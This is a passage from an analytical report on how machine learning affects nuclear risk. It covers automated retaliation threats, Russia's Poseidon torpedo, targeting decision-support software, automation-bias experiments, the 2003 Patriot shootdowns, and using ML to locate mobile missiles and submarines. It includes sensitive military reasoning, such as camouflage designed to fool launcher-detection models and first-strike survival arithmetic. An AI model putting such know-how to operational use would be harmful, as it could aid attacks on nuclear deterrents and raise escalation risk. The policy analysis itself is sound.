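| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
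| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Lower by 0.18 on a seven-point scale | No significant difference |

The first experiment told people outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might have an override. The effect on people's willingness to cross the line was no longer clear in the second experiment, so it may depend on people believing that nobody could stop the machine.

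Oddly, automation made members of Parliament less willing to defy Russia but did not make them think a nuclear attack significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The effect is also small, and a stricter test might not have found it, because the one used appears to have counted only differences in the predicted direction.

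Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. Compared with the vague warning, an explicit threat under human control moved the politicians 0.39 points towards backing down, and an automated one moved them 0.56 points. A leader could therefore get about 70 per cent of the benefit without automation.

The intelligence reports in the scenario also removed a difficulty that a real leader would face. An opponent cannot easily inspect launch software, and may suspect that the system is switched off or that someone can override it. Proving otherwise might mean revealing details that would help the opponent hack it. The experiment's trigger was also much less reliable than Perimeter's, since the software would have to tell an attack by NATO aircraft from a patrol. Even if a leader made the threat believable, the software might still mistake one for the other.

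Explicit threats also had a political downside, because they made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly add to these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that a government might be tempted to automate a threat, but weak evidence that it would gain much from it.

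### Poseidon

A weapon may also operate autonomously after a leader has ordered an attack. Russia's Poseidon is a large, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which a submarine would launch to cross an ocean by itself. Army Recognition's *Russia may begin first sea trials of Khabarovsk nuclear submarine in 2026* gives a reported speed of 60 to 70 knots and a depth of up to 1,000 metres. Navy Leaders' *Russia claims nuclear underwater drone test success* puts the estimated yield at two megatons and cites the analyst H I Sutton as saying it is unclear whether Russia intends the weapon for military targets or cities.

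Most of what is known about Poseidon's progress comes from Russian statements. Putin said in late October 2025 that Russia had launched one and, for the first time, run it on its nuclear reactor (The War Zone, *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims*). No independent confirmation appears to be public. American intelligence sources believed that an attempted test in 2022 had failed, according to Protothema's *Russia “tried & failed” to test “doomsday” Poseidon nuclear-powered torpedo* (2022).

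The evidence for the submarines is better. The Belgorod has taken the weapon into Arctic waters for tests, The Barents Observer reports, and Russia is building a base for Poseidon on its Pacific coast. The Khabarovsk, the first standard Poseidon carrier, was photographed in the White Sea in August 2026 on what Russian military bloggers called its first sea trials (The Insider, *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea*). None of these reports shows that the Khabarovsk is on patrol or that Russia has an operational Poseidon.

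A ballistic missile needs little autonomy, because its engines set its course in the first few minutes and it mostly coasts after that. Poseidon would have to keep track of its position for days, avoid the seabed and find its target. Programmed rules could handle much of this, for example by comparing sonar readings with a stored map. A learned model might be better at identifying sonar echoes or evading a pursuer. Russia has not said whether Poseidon uses one, and descriptions of the weapon as "autonomous" may mean only that nobody steers it.

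Loss of contact is a much bigger problem for a torpedo than for a missile because the torpedo's journey is so much longer. At 60 to 70 knots, a voyage of 7,000 kilometres would take 54 to 63 hours, compared with about half an hour for a missile. Seawater blocks almost all radio signals, so a torpedo at a depth of 1,000 metres could not receive ordinary messages. Two governments could agree on a ceasefire a day after the launch and be unable to call off the torpedo.

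Poseidon's designers would have to decide in advance what it should do if it received no signal. If it carried on, it might destroy a city after the war had ended. If it needed a fresh signal before attacking, an opponent could protect its coast by destroying Russia's transmitters, and the weapon would be useless for retaliation. It could also wait near the target for instructions, but this would leave a reactor and a warhead off a foreign coast, where they might break down or be seized. The "always/never" conflict of nuclear command is harder to resolve here because the weapon spends more than two days beyond anyone's reach.

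Poseidon's slowness helps strategic stability in one way: it would make the weapon a poor choice for a surprise attack on missiles or command centres, since the other side could fire long before it arrived. Because missile defences cannot stop Poseidon, having it for retaliation could also reassure Russia that it need not launch early. That reassurance would do less for stability if Russia sent Poseidons to sea as a precaution during a crisis, because it might be unable to call them back afterwards.

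## Indirect effects: speed, error and overreliance in conventional war

Machine learning used in conventional war could lead to a nuclear crisis even if a government keeps it out of its nuclear warning centres, missiles and torpedoes. A person who approves targets using a decision-support system such as Maven may act on wrong information or have too little time to check it.

### Three functions and their failures

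In their SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer divide the work of these systems into three functions, though one product may do all three. Descriptive software organises data into a picture of the situation, predictive software estimates what will happen next, and prescriptive software recommends a course of action.

Suppose State A is fighting a conventional war against State B, which has nuclear weapons, and six heavy lorries leave one of B's bases at night. A's descriptive software misleads A's officers by labelling the lorries as rocket artillery when they carry nuclear missiles. Correct labels can also mislead. If the display highlights vehicles moving towards the border and leaves out those moving away, a routine troop rotation looks like an advance. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that layout and phrasing can push an officer towards an escalatory conclusion even when the software recommends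 nothing.

A's software then predicts that the lorries will fire within the hour. Chernavskikh and Palayer think software may excel at predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but may fail when it has to infer intentions from behaviour. B may have moved the lorries to attack or to hide them, and A could not tell which from more images.

Finally, A's prescriptive software recommends a strike before the lorries reach a forest. This may serve the goal its developers set, such as destroying as many launchers as possible, but that goal leaves out the chance that B will interpret the strike as an attack on its nuclear forces. Similarly, the rules of some simulated crises gave language models little incentive to back down. If A's software is opaque, the officer cannot tell whether its recommendation accounts for how B might interpret the strike.

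The label is the easiest of the three outputs to check, because an analyst can compare it with the original image. An officer who receives only the recommendation would have to trace it back through the forecast to find the mistake.

### From a strike to a nuclear alert

The lorries could lead to a nuclear alert in five steps:

1. A's officers approve the strike within minutes, and A's missiles destroy the lorries. A's commanders believe they have hit rocket artillery.
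2. B's leaders learn that they have lost six nuclear missiles. They know nothing about the wrong label, and a precise attack on a hidden nuclear unit looks deliberate.
3. Within the hour, A also strikes a radar and a command post that its staff had listed for conventional reasons. B's leaders see a pattern.
4. B asks for an explanation, but A first has to find out what it hit. More strikes land before A can answer.
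5. B disperses its remaining nuclear missiles and raises their readiness. A's satellites detect the movement, and A's predictive software reports preparations for a launch.

People could interrupt this sequence at any step, and an alert is far from a launch. But the sequence could also happen without the labelling error. Even if the lorries had carried rocket artillery, B might have read three precise strikes in an hour as the start of a campaign to disarm it. Slower planners might have spread the same strikes over several days, leaving time for B to protest and for A to give assurances. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, lists this loss of opportunities to de-escalate as one of four ways military AI could destabilise deterrence.

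The danger of the last step depends on how B keeps its weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer contrast Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes, with China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A state that stores them apart has longer to discover a mistake. Its alert might also be easier to see, because crews would have to move warheads to the missiles. A might then be tempted to attack before they finished.

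### How long reviewers have

The US air campaign against Iran suggests how little time staff might have to catch a wrong label. More than 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. The staff time available for each target is the reviewers' total working minutes divided by the number of targets. The table assumes that reviewers work 12 hours a day and do nothing else. Its last column uses the faster pace of the campaign's first day.

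| Reviewers | Staff time per target at 342 a day | Staff time per target at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | 70 hours | 24 hours |

The real number of reviewers is not public. The rows for 20 and 2,000 reviewers match the sizes of the Army's Maven exercise cell and its 2003 predecessor, both of which did much more than review. The rows for ten and one match the size of Central Command's civilian-protection team before and after its cuts.

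The averages also do not account for bottlenecks. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each examine every target, a staff of 20 has 14 minutes for each examination instead of 42. If one commander must approve every strike, that commander has two minutes per target, regardless of the number of analysts.

About 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning that they appeared when aircraft were already in the air, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). Staff could study many of the other 9,000 for weeks or years beforehand, but they can study a dynamic target only until it moves or the aircraft run low on fuel. Mobile missile launchers are typical dynamic targets, so in a war with a nuclear-armed state, the targets that most need careful checking could be among those that staff have the least time to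 check.

### What commanders do with the time they save

Supporters of these systems reply that faster analysis gives people more time to think. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which software handles technical details and users spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war. Software could also prevent errors directly, for example by comparing each proposed target with a list of known nuclear sites.

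Software that speeds up target preparation leaves more time to check each target only if commanders don't add too many targets. Suppose 20 people each work 12 hours a day and together handle 60 targets a day. If preparing a target by hand takes three hours of staff time, they have one hour left to check each one. If software cuts preparation to ten minutes and the number of targets stays the same, they have almost four hours for each check. Checking time falls below the original hour once they handle more than about 205 targets a day, and at 342 it is only 32 minutes.

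CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that armed forces deliberate less when they come to associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that software that finds targets much faster also weakens one source of restraint. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that bitter enemies might cause as much destruction without the software.

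Shereshevsky's argument concerns civilians, but it also applies to nuclear risk, since a force that runs out of ordinary targets may move on to sites closer to the enemy's nuclear weapons. As one remedy, Shereshevsky suggests that the law could allow software-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. This would spare many civilians but increase the nuclear risk, because the most valuable military targets include the radars and command posts that a nuclear-armed opponent most needs.

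Even if A uses the time it saves for thought, B gains no time unless A also slows its strikes, because B's leaders still have to interpret each attack as it arrives.

### Experiments on automation bias

More time to review a target helps only if reviewers are willing to overrule the software, and automation bias would make them reluctant to. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

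In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

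In the easier rounds with an algorithm, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. These figures appear to include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent).

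Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. If half the advice was correct, the cadets would have rejected almost nine in ten correct suggestions, even though they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet kept an answer that already matched the advice.

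*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a more realistic task. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a replica of a real targeting system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation.

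This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's judgement to a person's. It does not show how often they would approve a bad target, because people can trust software less than human analysts and still trust both too much. Explanations may not help if the underlying data are wrong. At Minab, a display of the supporting data would have shown a Revolutionary Guard facility, and a reviewer would have had reason to doubt that only if the display also showed how old the record was.

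In a third experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners. Each cadet watched 12 short videos of a person approaching or passing friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. Some videos had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by vision software. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see what the person was carrying. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

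Senior officers also seem selective about when they trust AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. The survey measured stated trust rather than behaviour.

These results count against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a machine suggests, but the conditions made overreliance less likely than it might be in a war. West Point cadets answered before they saw the advice, whereas Maven's users may see the software's suggestion first. Much of the advice was also wrong, and a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better experiment would measure how many of the rare errors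 tired officers catch when they review hundreds of mostly correct recommendations.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known failures of this kind in combat involved Patriot, a US air defence system. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew's radar display showed a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) coming straight towards them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

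FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the ministry suspected a power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, although the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working normally. The ministry also named Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and training as key factors. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world.

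Two days later, another Patriot battery locked its radar on to a US F-16 fighter, and the pilot responded by attacking the radar (Trench Art, *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*). On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated the incidents. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar aircraft that were tracking friendly planes. According to SpaceNews, the board still called Patriot's overall performance in missile defence a "substantial success".

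Automation bias therefore explains only part of what happened. A more sceptical crew would still have needed another source of information, and the radar aircraft that could have provided it were not connected. The system classified targets using programmed rules, not machine learning. A learned classifier might have distinguished a Tornado from a missile more accurately, but it would not have fixed the transponder or the communications.

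Distrust of a system can be as deadly as overreliance on it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The Patriot incidents were between allies, so British and American investigators could compare evidence afterwards. An enemy government would not have that access. The F-16 incident is especially relevant to escalation because the pilot took a mistaken radar lock for an attack and fired on the battery, although both were on the same side and neither had meant to start a fight.

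### When opposing systems react to each other

Two automated systems could repeat this exchange much faster. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, warn that volatile interactions between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles, or automated responses to cyber attacks, could cause unintended escalation. This could happen even if each system worked as its designers intended.

A small difference in settings can cause escalation. Suppose both sides program their drones and defences to respond to any hostile activity with 20 per cent more of their own. After 13 responses, the activity has grown more than tenfold. Leaders have nearly two weeks to notice and intervene if staff on each side take a day over each response, but only 13 minutes if software responds every minute. If each response is instead 10 per cent smaller than the one before, the activity falls to about a quarter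 of its original level after 13 responses. Each side can test its own settings, but not how they would interact with an opponent's secret ones.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which such a loop leads to nuclear war. In 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a crewless Chinese vessel. China's software classifies the collision as a provocation and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's software classifies these moves as aggressive and automatically deploys coastal missile batteries. A limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

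The early steps are plausible, but the last is much less so. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so a nuclear exchange would have to involve another nuclear power, presumably the United States. Someone would also have to decide to use nuclear weapons, and China has affirmed that people will make that decision. The scenario is more useful for showing how a minor collision could become a conventional battle before diplomats could intervene.

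Limits on automatic responses would reduce this risk even without an agreement between the two sides. A navy could, for example, let its drones evade and report but require a person to approve any use of force. Waiting for approval would slow the defence against a real attack, which is why crews sometimes switch air defences to automatic.

### Smaller fights under nuclear deadlock

The stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s, suggests that governments may still enter fights that could set off such a chain. If two states both have a secure second-strike capability, neither has much reason to start an all-out nuclear war. Both may then feel safer about starting smaller fights, because each expects the other to stop short of nuclear weapons.

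*Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) compares two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line" version, nuclear deadlock limits the fighting, so a small clash has a negligible risk of becoming a nuclear war. In the "brinkmanship" version, every clash carries some risk of getting out of control, and governments exploit that shared risk to force concessions. Johnson favours the second version and thinks faster, more complex weapons will make clashes harder to control.

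Better software might prevent some accidents without making brinkmanship safer. Johnson cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's analogy of a game of chicken, in which better brakes let both drivers go faster and frighten each other just as much. Crewless weapons could have a similar effect by letting a government start a clash without risking its own pilots or sailors. If these weapons doubled the number of clashes, the average nuclear risk per clash would have to halve for the total risk to stay the same.

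The evidence for the paradox comes mostly from two pairs of rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan. Johnson wrote in 2024 that there had been no AI-enabled war between nuclear powers. The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, in which the Indian army says it used AI, may have come closest to one. Both states fought below the nuclear threshold, which fits the paradox, but this does not show whether the software made the conflict more likely or harder to contain.

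A machine-learning decision-support system does not appear to have been decisive in any publicly documented crisis between nuclear-armed states. In the nearest reported case, a mistaken American intelligence report almost led US troops to board a Chinese ship. The Soviet VRYAN program is a more distant comparison because it predated modern machine learning and was not built for conventional war. Armed forces seldom disclose which software influenced a decision, so a case could have gone unnoticed outside government.

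## Indirect effects: finding and threatening nuclear forces

Nuclear-armed rivals can expect a small war to stay small only while each believes it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. This second-strike capability depends mostly on weapons the enemy cannot find, such as submarines at sea and missiles on lorries, because the enemy knows where missile silos are. Machine learning that helped to locate these hidden weapons would raise nuclear risk even if it were not part of any nuclear system. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the US think tank FPRI, argues that the hunt for missiles on lorries already gives the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear deterrents.

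### Finding a missile on a lorry

A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. The search for one starts with images of large areas. The US company Planet photographs the whole Earth every day with more than 150 small satellites, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Each pixel is about 4 metres across, so a launcher 20 metres long appears as a streak about five pixels long.

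Change-detection software then compares images of the same place from different days and flags changes, such as an empty garage at a missile base or fresh tracks into a forest. A camera or radar can take more detailed images of those spots, and a recognition model can help identify any launchers in them. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that states can train such models on pictures of launchers from military parades.

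A model trained on parade photographs may not reliably recognise missiles in satellite images. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly above. The program was correct about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence.

Ordinary traffic is a bigger problem. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a model which mislabels only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. If other intelligence narrowed the search to 10,000 vehicles per launcher, the model would produce only one false target for each real one. Machine learning may therefore help most by ruling out places to search.

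Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have for about 30 per cent of hours over land, so continuous tracking requires radar. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion. They would have been able to image a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, though each surveys about a hundredth as much ground. By that rough measure, 2,100 small satellites could replace the 21 large ones for $10 billion to $21 billion, excluding launch and running costs.

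### Hitting the launcher before it moves

A launcher can keep driving while a weapon flies towards its last known position. In an example with invented numbers, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 20 kilometres in 30 minutes. If a nuclear warhead destroyed launchers within 4 kilometres of the explosion, an attacker would need at least 25 warheads to cover that circle. With a delay of ten minutes, the attacker would need at least three. A launcher that has to stay on roads could not reach the whole circle, but the required number of warheads grows with the square of the delay and the square of the launcher's speed, so faster launchers are better protected.

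Crews have other simple defences, such as parking in tunnels, hanging nets over roads, building decoys and moving in short bursts at night. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a nuclear missile that would travel in a vehicle disguised as an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think even the sharpest satellite images would not have shown a difference between it and the hundreds of thousands of real lorries, and a recognition model cannot use a difference that the sensor does not record.

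Patterns designed to fool one image model often fool models built by other developers. An army could therefore use its own launcher detector to design camouflage that might also fool the enemy's, without having access to the enemy's detector. If it kept the camouflage secret until a war, the enemy would have no examples to train on.

MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated radar satellites tracking mobile launchers for a nuclear attack. Tracking them required at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures such as nets could defeat the satellites. Small satellites may have lowered the price since then, but they do not eliminate the problem of nets. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argued that other scholars had vastly underestimated the difficulty because they assumed crews would use their launchers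 badly.

The defender also cannot be certain that its forces would survive. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles, but concluded that the US arsenal was so large that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed.

### Listening for submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Underwater microphones pick up a submarine's faint noise along with the much louder noise of ships, waves and animals. A machine learning model can search these recordings for weak patterns and combine the patterns from several microphones. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of such recordings offered a real, though incremental, improvement.

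Better software might bring only modest gains. If it can detect sounds half as strong as before, and a sound's strength falls with the square of distance, each microphone's range grows by about 40 per cent and the area it covers doubles. That would be valuable in a narrow strait but would make little difference in an ocean.

Other signals fade even faster. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look, but a submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, produces no detectable waves. A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance shrinks with the cube of distance. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a quiet submarine from a few hundred metres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a quantum sensor at the theoretical limit might detect one from 10 kilometres.

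Even with that range, a navy would need more than 80,000 sensors to watch 26 million square kilometres, about 7 per cent of the world's oceans. With a range of 300 metres, it would need about 90 million. Drones would reduce the number if they could wait outside a port and follow each submarine as it left. DARPA has funded work on underwater drones that might eventually do this. Winter-Levy pointed out that most such drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. The submarine's own navy could also chase them away, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys.

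Cote (2019) argues that a submarine's safety depends on which country owns it, which country is looking for it and where. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Russian and Chinese missile submarines now tend to stay near home, where their own forces can protect them.

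*Transparent Oceans?*, by an Australian team (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), warns that the task of escaping detection may become "insuperable". Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to today's survivable missile submarines, and Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's view that they will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. The optimists have the stronger argument for now, because each signal weakens quickly, but their case is less certain for sensors not yet invented.

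Hunting submarines could lead to escalation even if a navy cannot track all of them. Stefanick (2025) points out that navies hunt submarines mostly for a conventional purpose, to protect ships and land targets from attack submarines. A drone network built for this task could come across a missile submarine by chance. The country that owns the submarine might lose a vessel carrying much of its nuclear force and conclude that a disarming attack had begun.

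### How many launchers would survive

A simple model shows how effective an attack on hidden weapons would have to be. Suppose a state has N launchers and an attack destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, N × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p^N.

| Probability of destroying each launcher | Launchers | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
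|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Shared errors, average 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 33% |
| Shared errors, average 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 74% |

Even 0.9 is a high value for p, because the attacker has to identify a launcher, track it until the weapon arrives and then destroy it. If each of those steps works 97 per cent of the time, p is only 0.91. The attacker would need a p of 0.999 to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers.

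Having many weapons protects a state even when each one is quite vulnerable. In 2019 the United States had more than 1,750 warheads deployed, and Kallenborn (2019) argues in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* that the most important reason for having so many is to survive a first strike.

The last two rows are calculated without assuming independence. Suppose the attacker's software works as intended nine times in ten, giving a p of 0.99. The rest of the time, the defender has camouflage that works against it everywhere, and p falls to 0.09. The average p is still 0.9, so the average number of survivors does not change. But the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises from almost nothing to 33 per cent, and when the software fails, about 91 launchers survive.

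Shared errors make both complete success and complete failure more likely. An attacker that had tested its software only in peacetime could not easily tell which to expect. A cautious leader would focus on the one-in-ten chance of facing 91 missiles, while a leader who already thought war was unavoidable might focus on the 33 per cent chance of success.

Missile defences would matter most if only a few missiles survived a first strike, which is more likely with a small arsenal. If a defence stopped each missile with a probability of 0.7, it would stop both of two missiles about half the time, but all of ten only about 3 per cent of the time.

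### Plans to stop missiles before launch

An attacker could also try to disable missiles before launch, an approach known as "left of launch". The methods include cyber attacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. A New Republic article critical of the idea traces the term to a 2014 memo in which the heads of the US Army and Navy asked for a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defence. In 2019 a Trump administration review made attacks on missiles before launch part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and the protection of targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

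Software could help by predicting launches. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2018 Reuters report of a secret US programme to train algorithms to find signs of launch preparations in North Korea and elsewhere. The US company Rhombus Power sells forecasting software to the Air Force. Its system reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, 78 per cent of which were right.

Nobody can tell whether 78 per cent is good without knowing what the system predicted. Launches are rare, so a program that always predicted "no launch" might score higher. Forecasts can also calm a crisis. Officials at the company Rhombus say its software showed that activity at Pakistani bases was harmless, though India might have mistaken it for nuclear preparations.

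Striking before launch makes some military sense against a country with few missiles, if war has clearly begun. But the threat of such a strike also gives that country a reason to fire early. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. A strike based on a mistaken forecast of a North Korean launch could therefore cause a real one.

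### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force in Operation Spider's Web. Its security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in wooden cabins on lorries, and launched them near several air bases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft, including long-range bombers. US officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

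SIPRI includes attacks on Russian bomber bases among cases in which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones. The label is accurate, but the software seems to have done less than it implies. According to the Ukrainian security service, human operators controlled the drones, and some that lost their signal used AI to finish a preplanned route. Ordinary attack drones at the front now use similar terminal guidance.

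Ukraine did not need machine learning to find the bombers, because large aircraft parked in the open at known bases are visible in commercial satellite images. The hard part was getting the drones close to them. The operation is therefore good evidence that cheap drones can destroy exposed nuclear-capable aircraft, but very little evidence of how vulnerable missiles in forests or submarines at sea are.

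Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 puts more emphasis on attacks from the air and explicitly mentions drones. It also allows nuclear use if an attack on critical sites would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. Still, Russia responded with conventional attacks.

Russia's restraint has at least two plausible explanations. Its land-based missiles and submarines were intact, so its second-strike capability was not in doubt. It had also been using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an obvious non-nuclear motive for attacking them. A country that kept most of its nuclear weapons on a few airfields might have reacted very differently.

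### When fear is enough

A government has to act on what it believes about its enemy's abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the mere impression that an opponent can locate nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. Suppose a state has 20 launchers and its enemy actually has a 60% chance of destroying each one, so that about eight would survive an attack. If the state's leaders believe the chance is 99%, they will expect to lose all 20, and the enemy cannot reassure them without revealing how its surveillance works.

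One response is to build more weapons. In the model, a state that wants two launchers to survive on average needs 20 if p is 0.9 and 200 if p is 0.99. A modest improvement in an enemy's software, or a rumour of one, could therefore seem to justify a tenfold build-up. The extra weapons would alarm the enemy, even if the state wanted them only for retaliation.

Other responses, such as relying on launch on warning or delegating launch authority, are quicker and more dangerous. Leaders can also send launchers out of their bases early, but Fetter and Sankaran warn that an enemy whose satellites detect the preparations could be tempted to attack before the launchers disperse. Each side might then act early because it expected the other to do so.

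China's build-up is the main disputed case. By outside estimates, its stockpile grew from roughly 300 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and it built more than 300 new missile silos. SIPRI thinks one cause is probably concern about whether China's deterrent would survive advanced US conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous. In a 2022 joint statement, China and Russia denounced US missile defences and precise non-nuclear weapons intended for "disarming strikes".

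Others think China wants great-power status, or protection from American nuclear threats in a war over Taiwan. The silos fit more than one explanation. A government worried only about being found would do better to buy submarines and mobile launchers, because satellites can easily find silos. But several hundred silos would force an attacker to use many warheads, and would also suit launch on warning. Fear of American weapons probably played a part, but there is little public evidence that fear of machine learning in particular did.

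### Whether large arsenals can still survive

The debate over whether nuclear forces could survive an attack predates the recent progress in AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, and that the United States should improve its ability to attack them. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduced a set of articles that mostly reached the opposite conclusion. They assessed the US ability to limit the damage from retaliation by destroying an enemy's weapons first, and Glaser summed up the prospects for doing so as "poor and declining".

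One reason is that the attacker must succeed against every kind of weapon at once. Suppose it has a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, as in the table, and a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the enemy's ten submarines at sea. Its chance of destroying everything is then only about 13 per cent, before counting silos and bombers. According to Winter-Levy, one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also could not rehearse such an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, doubted that a president would simply trust an AI system to locate all of China's weapons.

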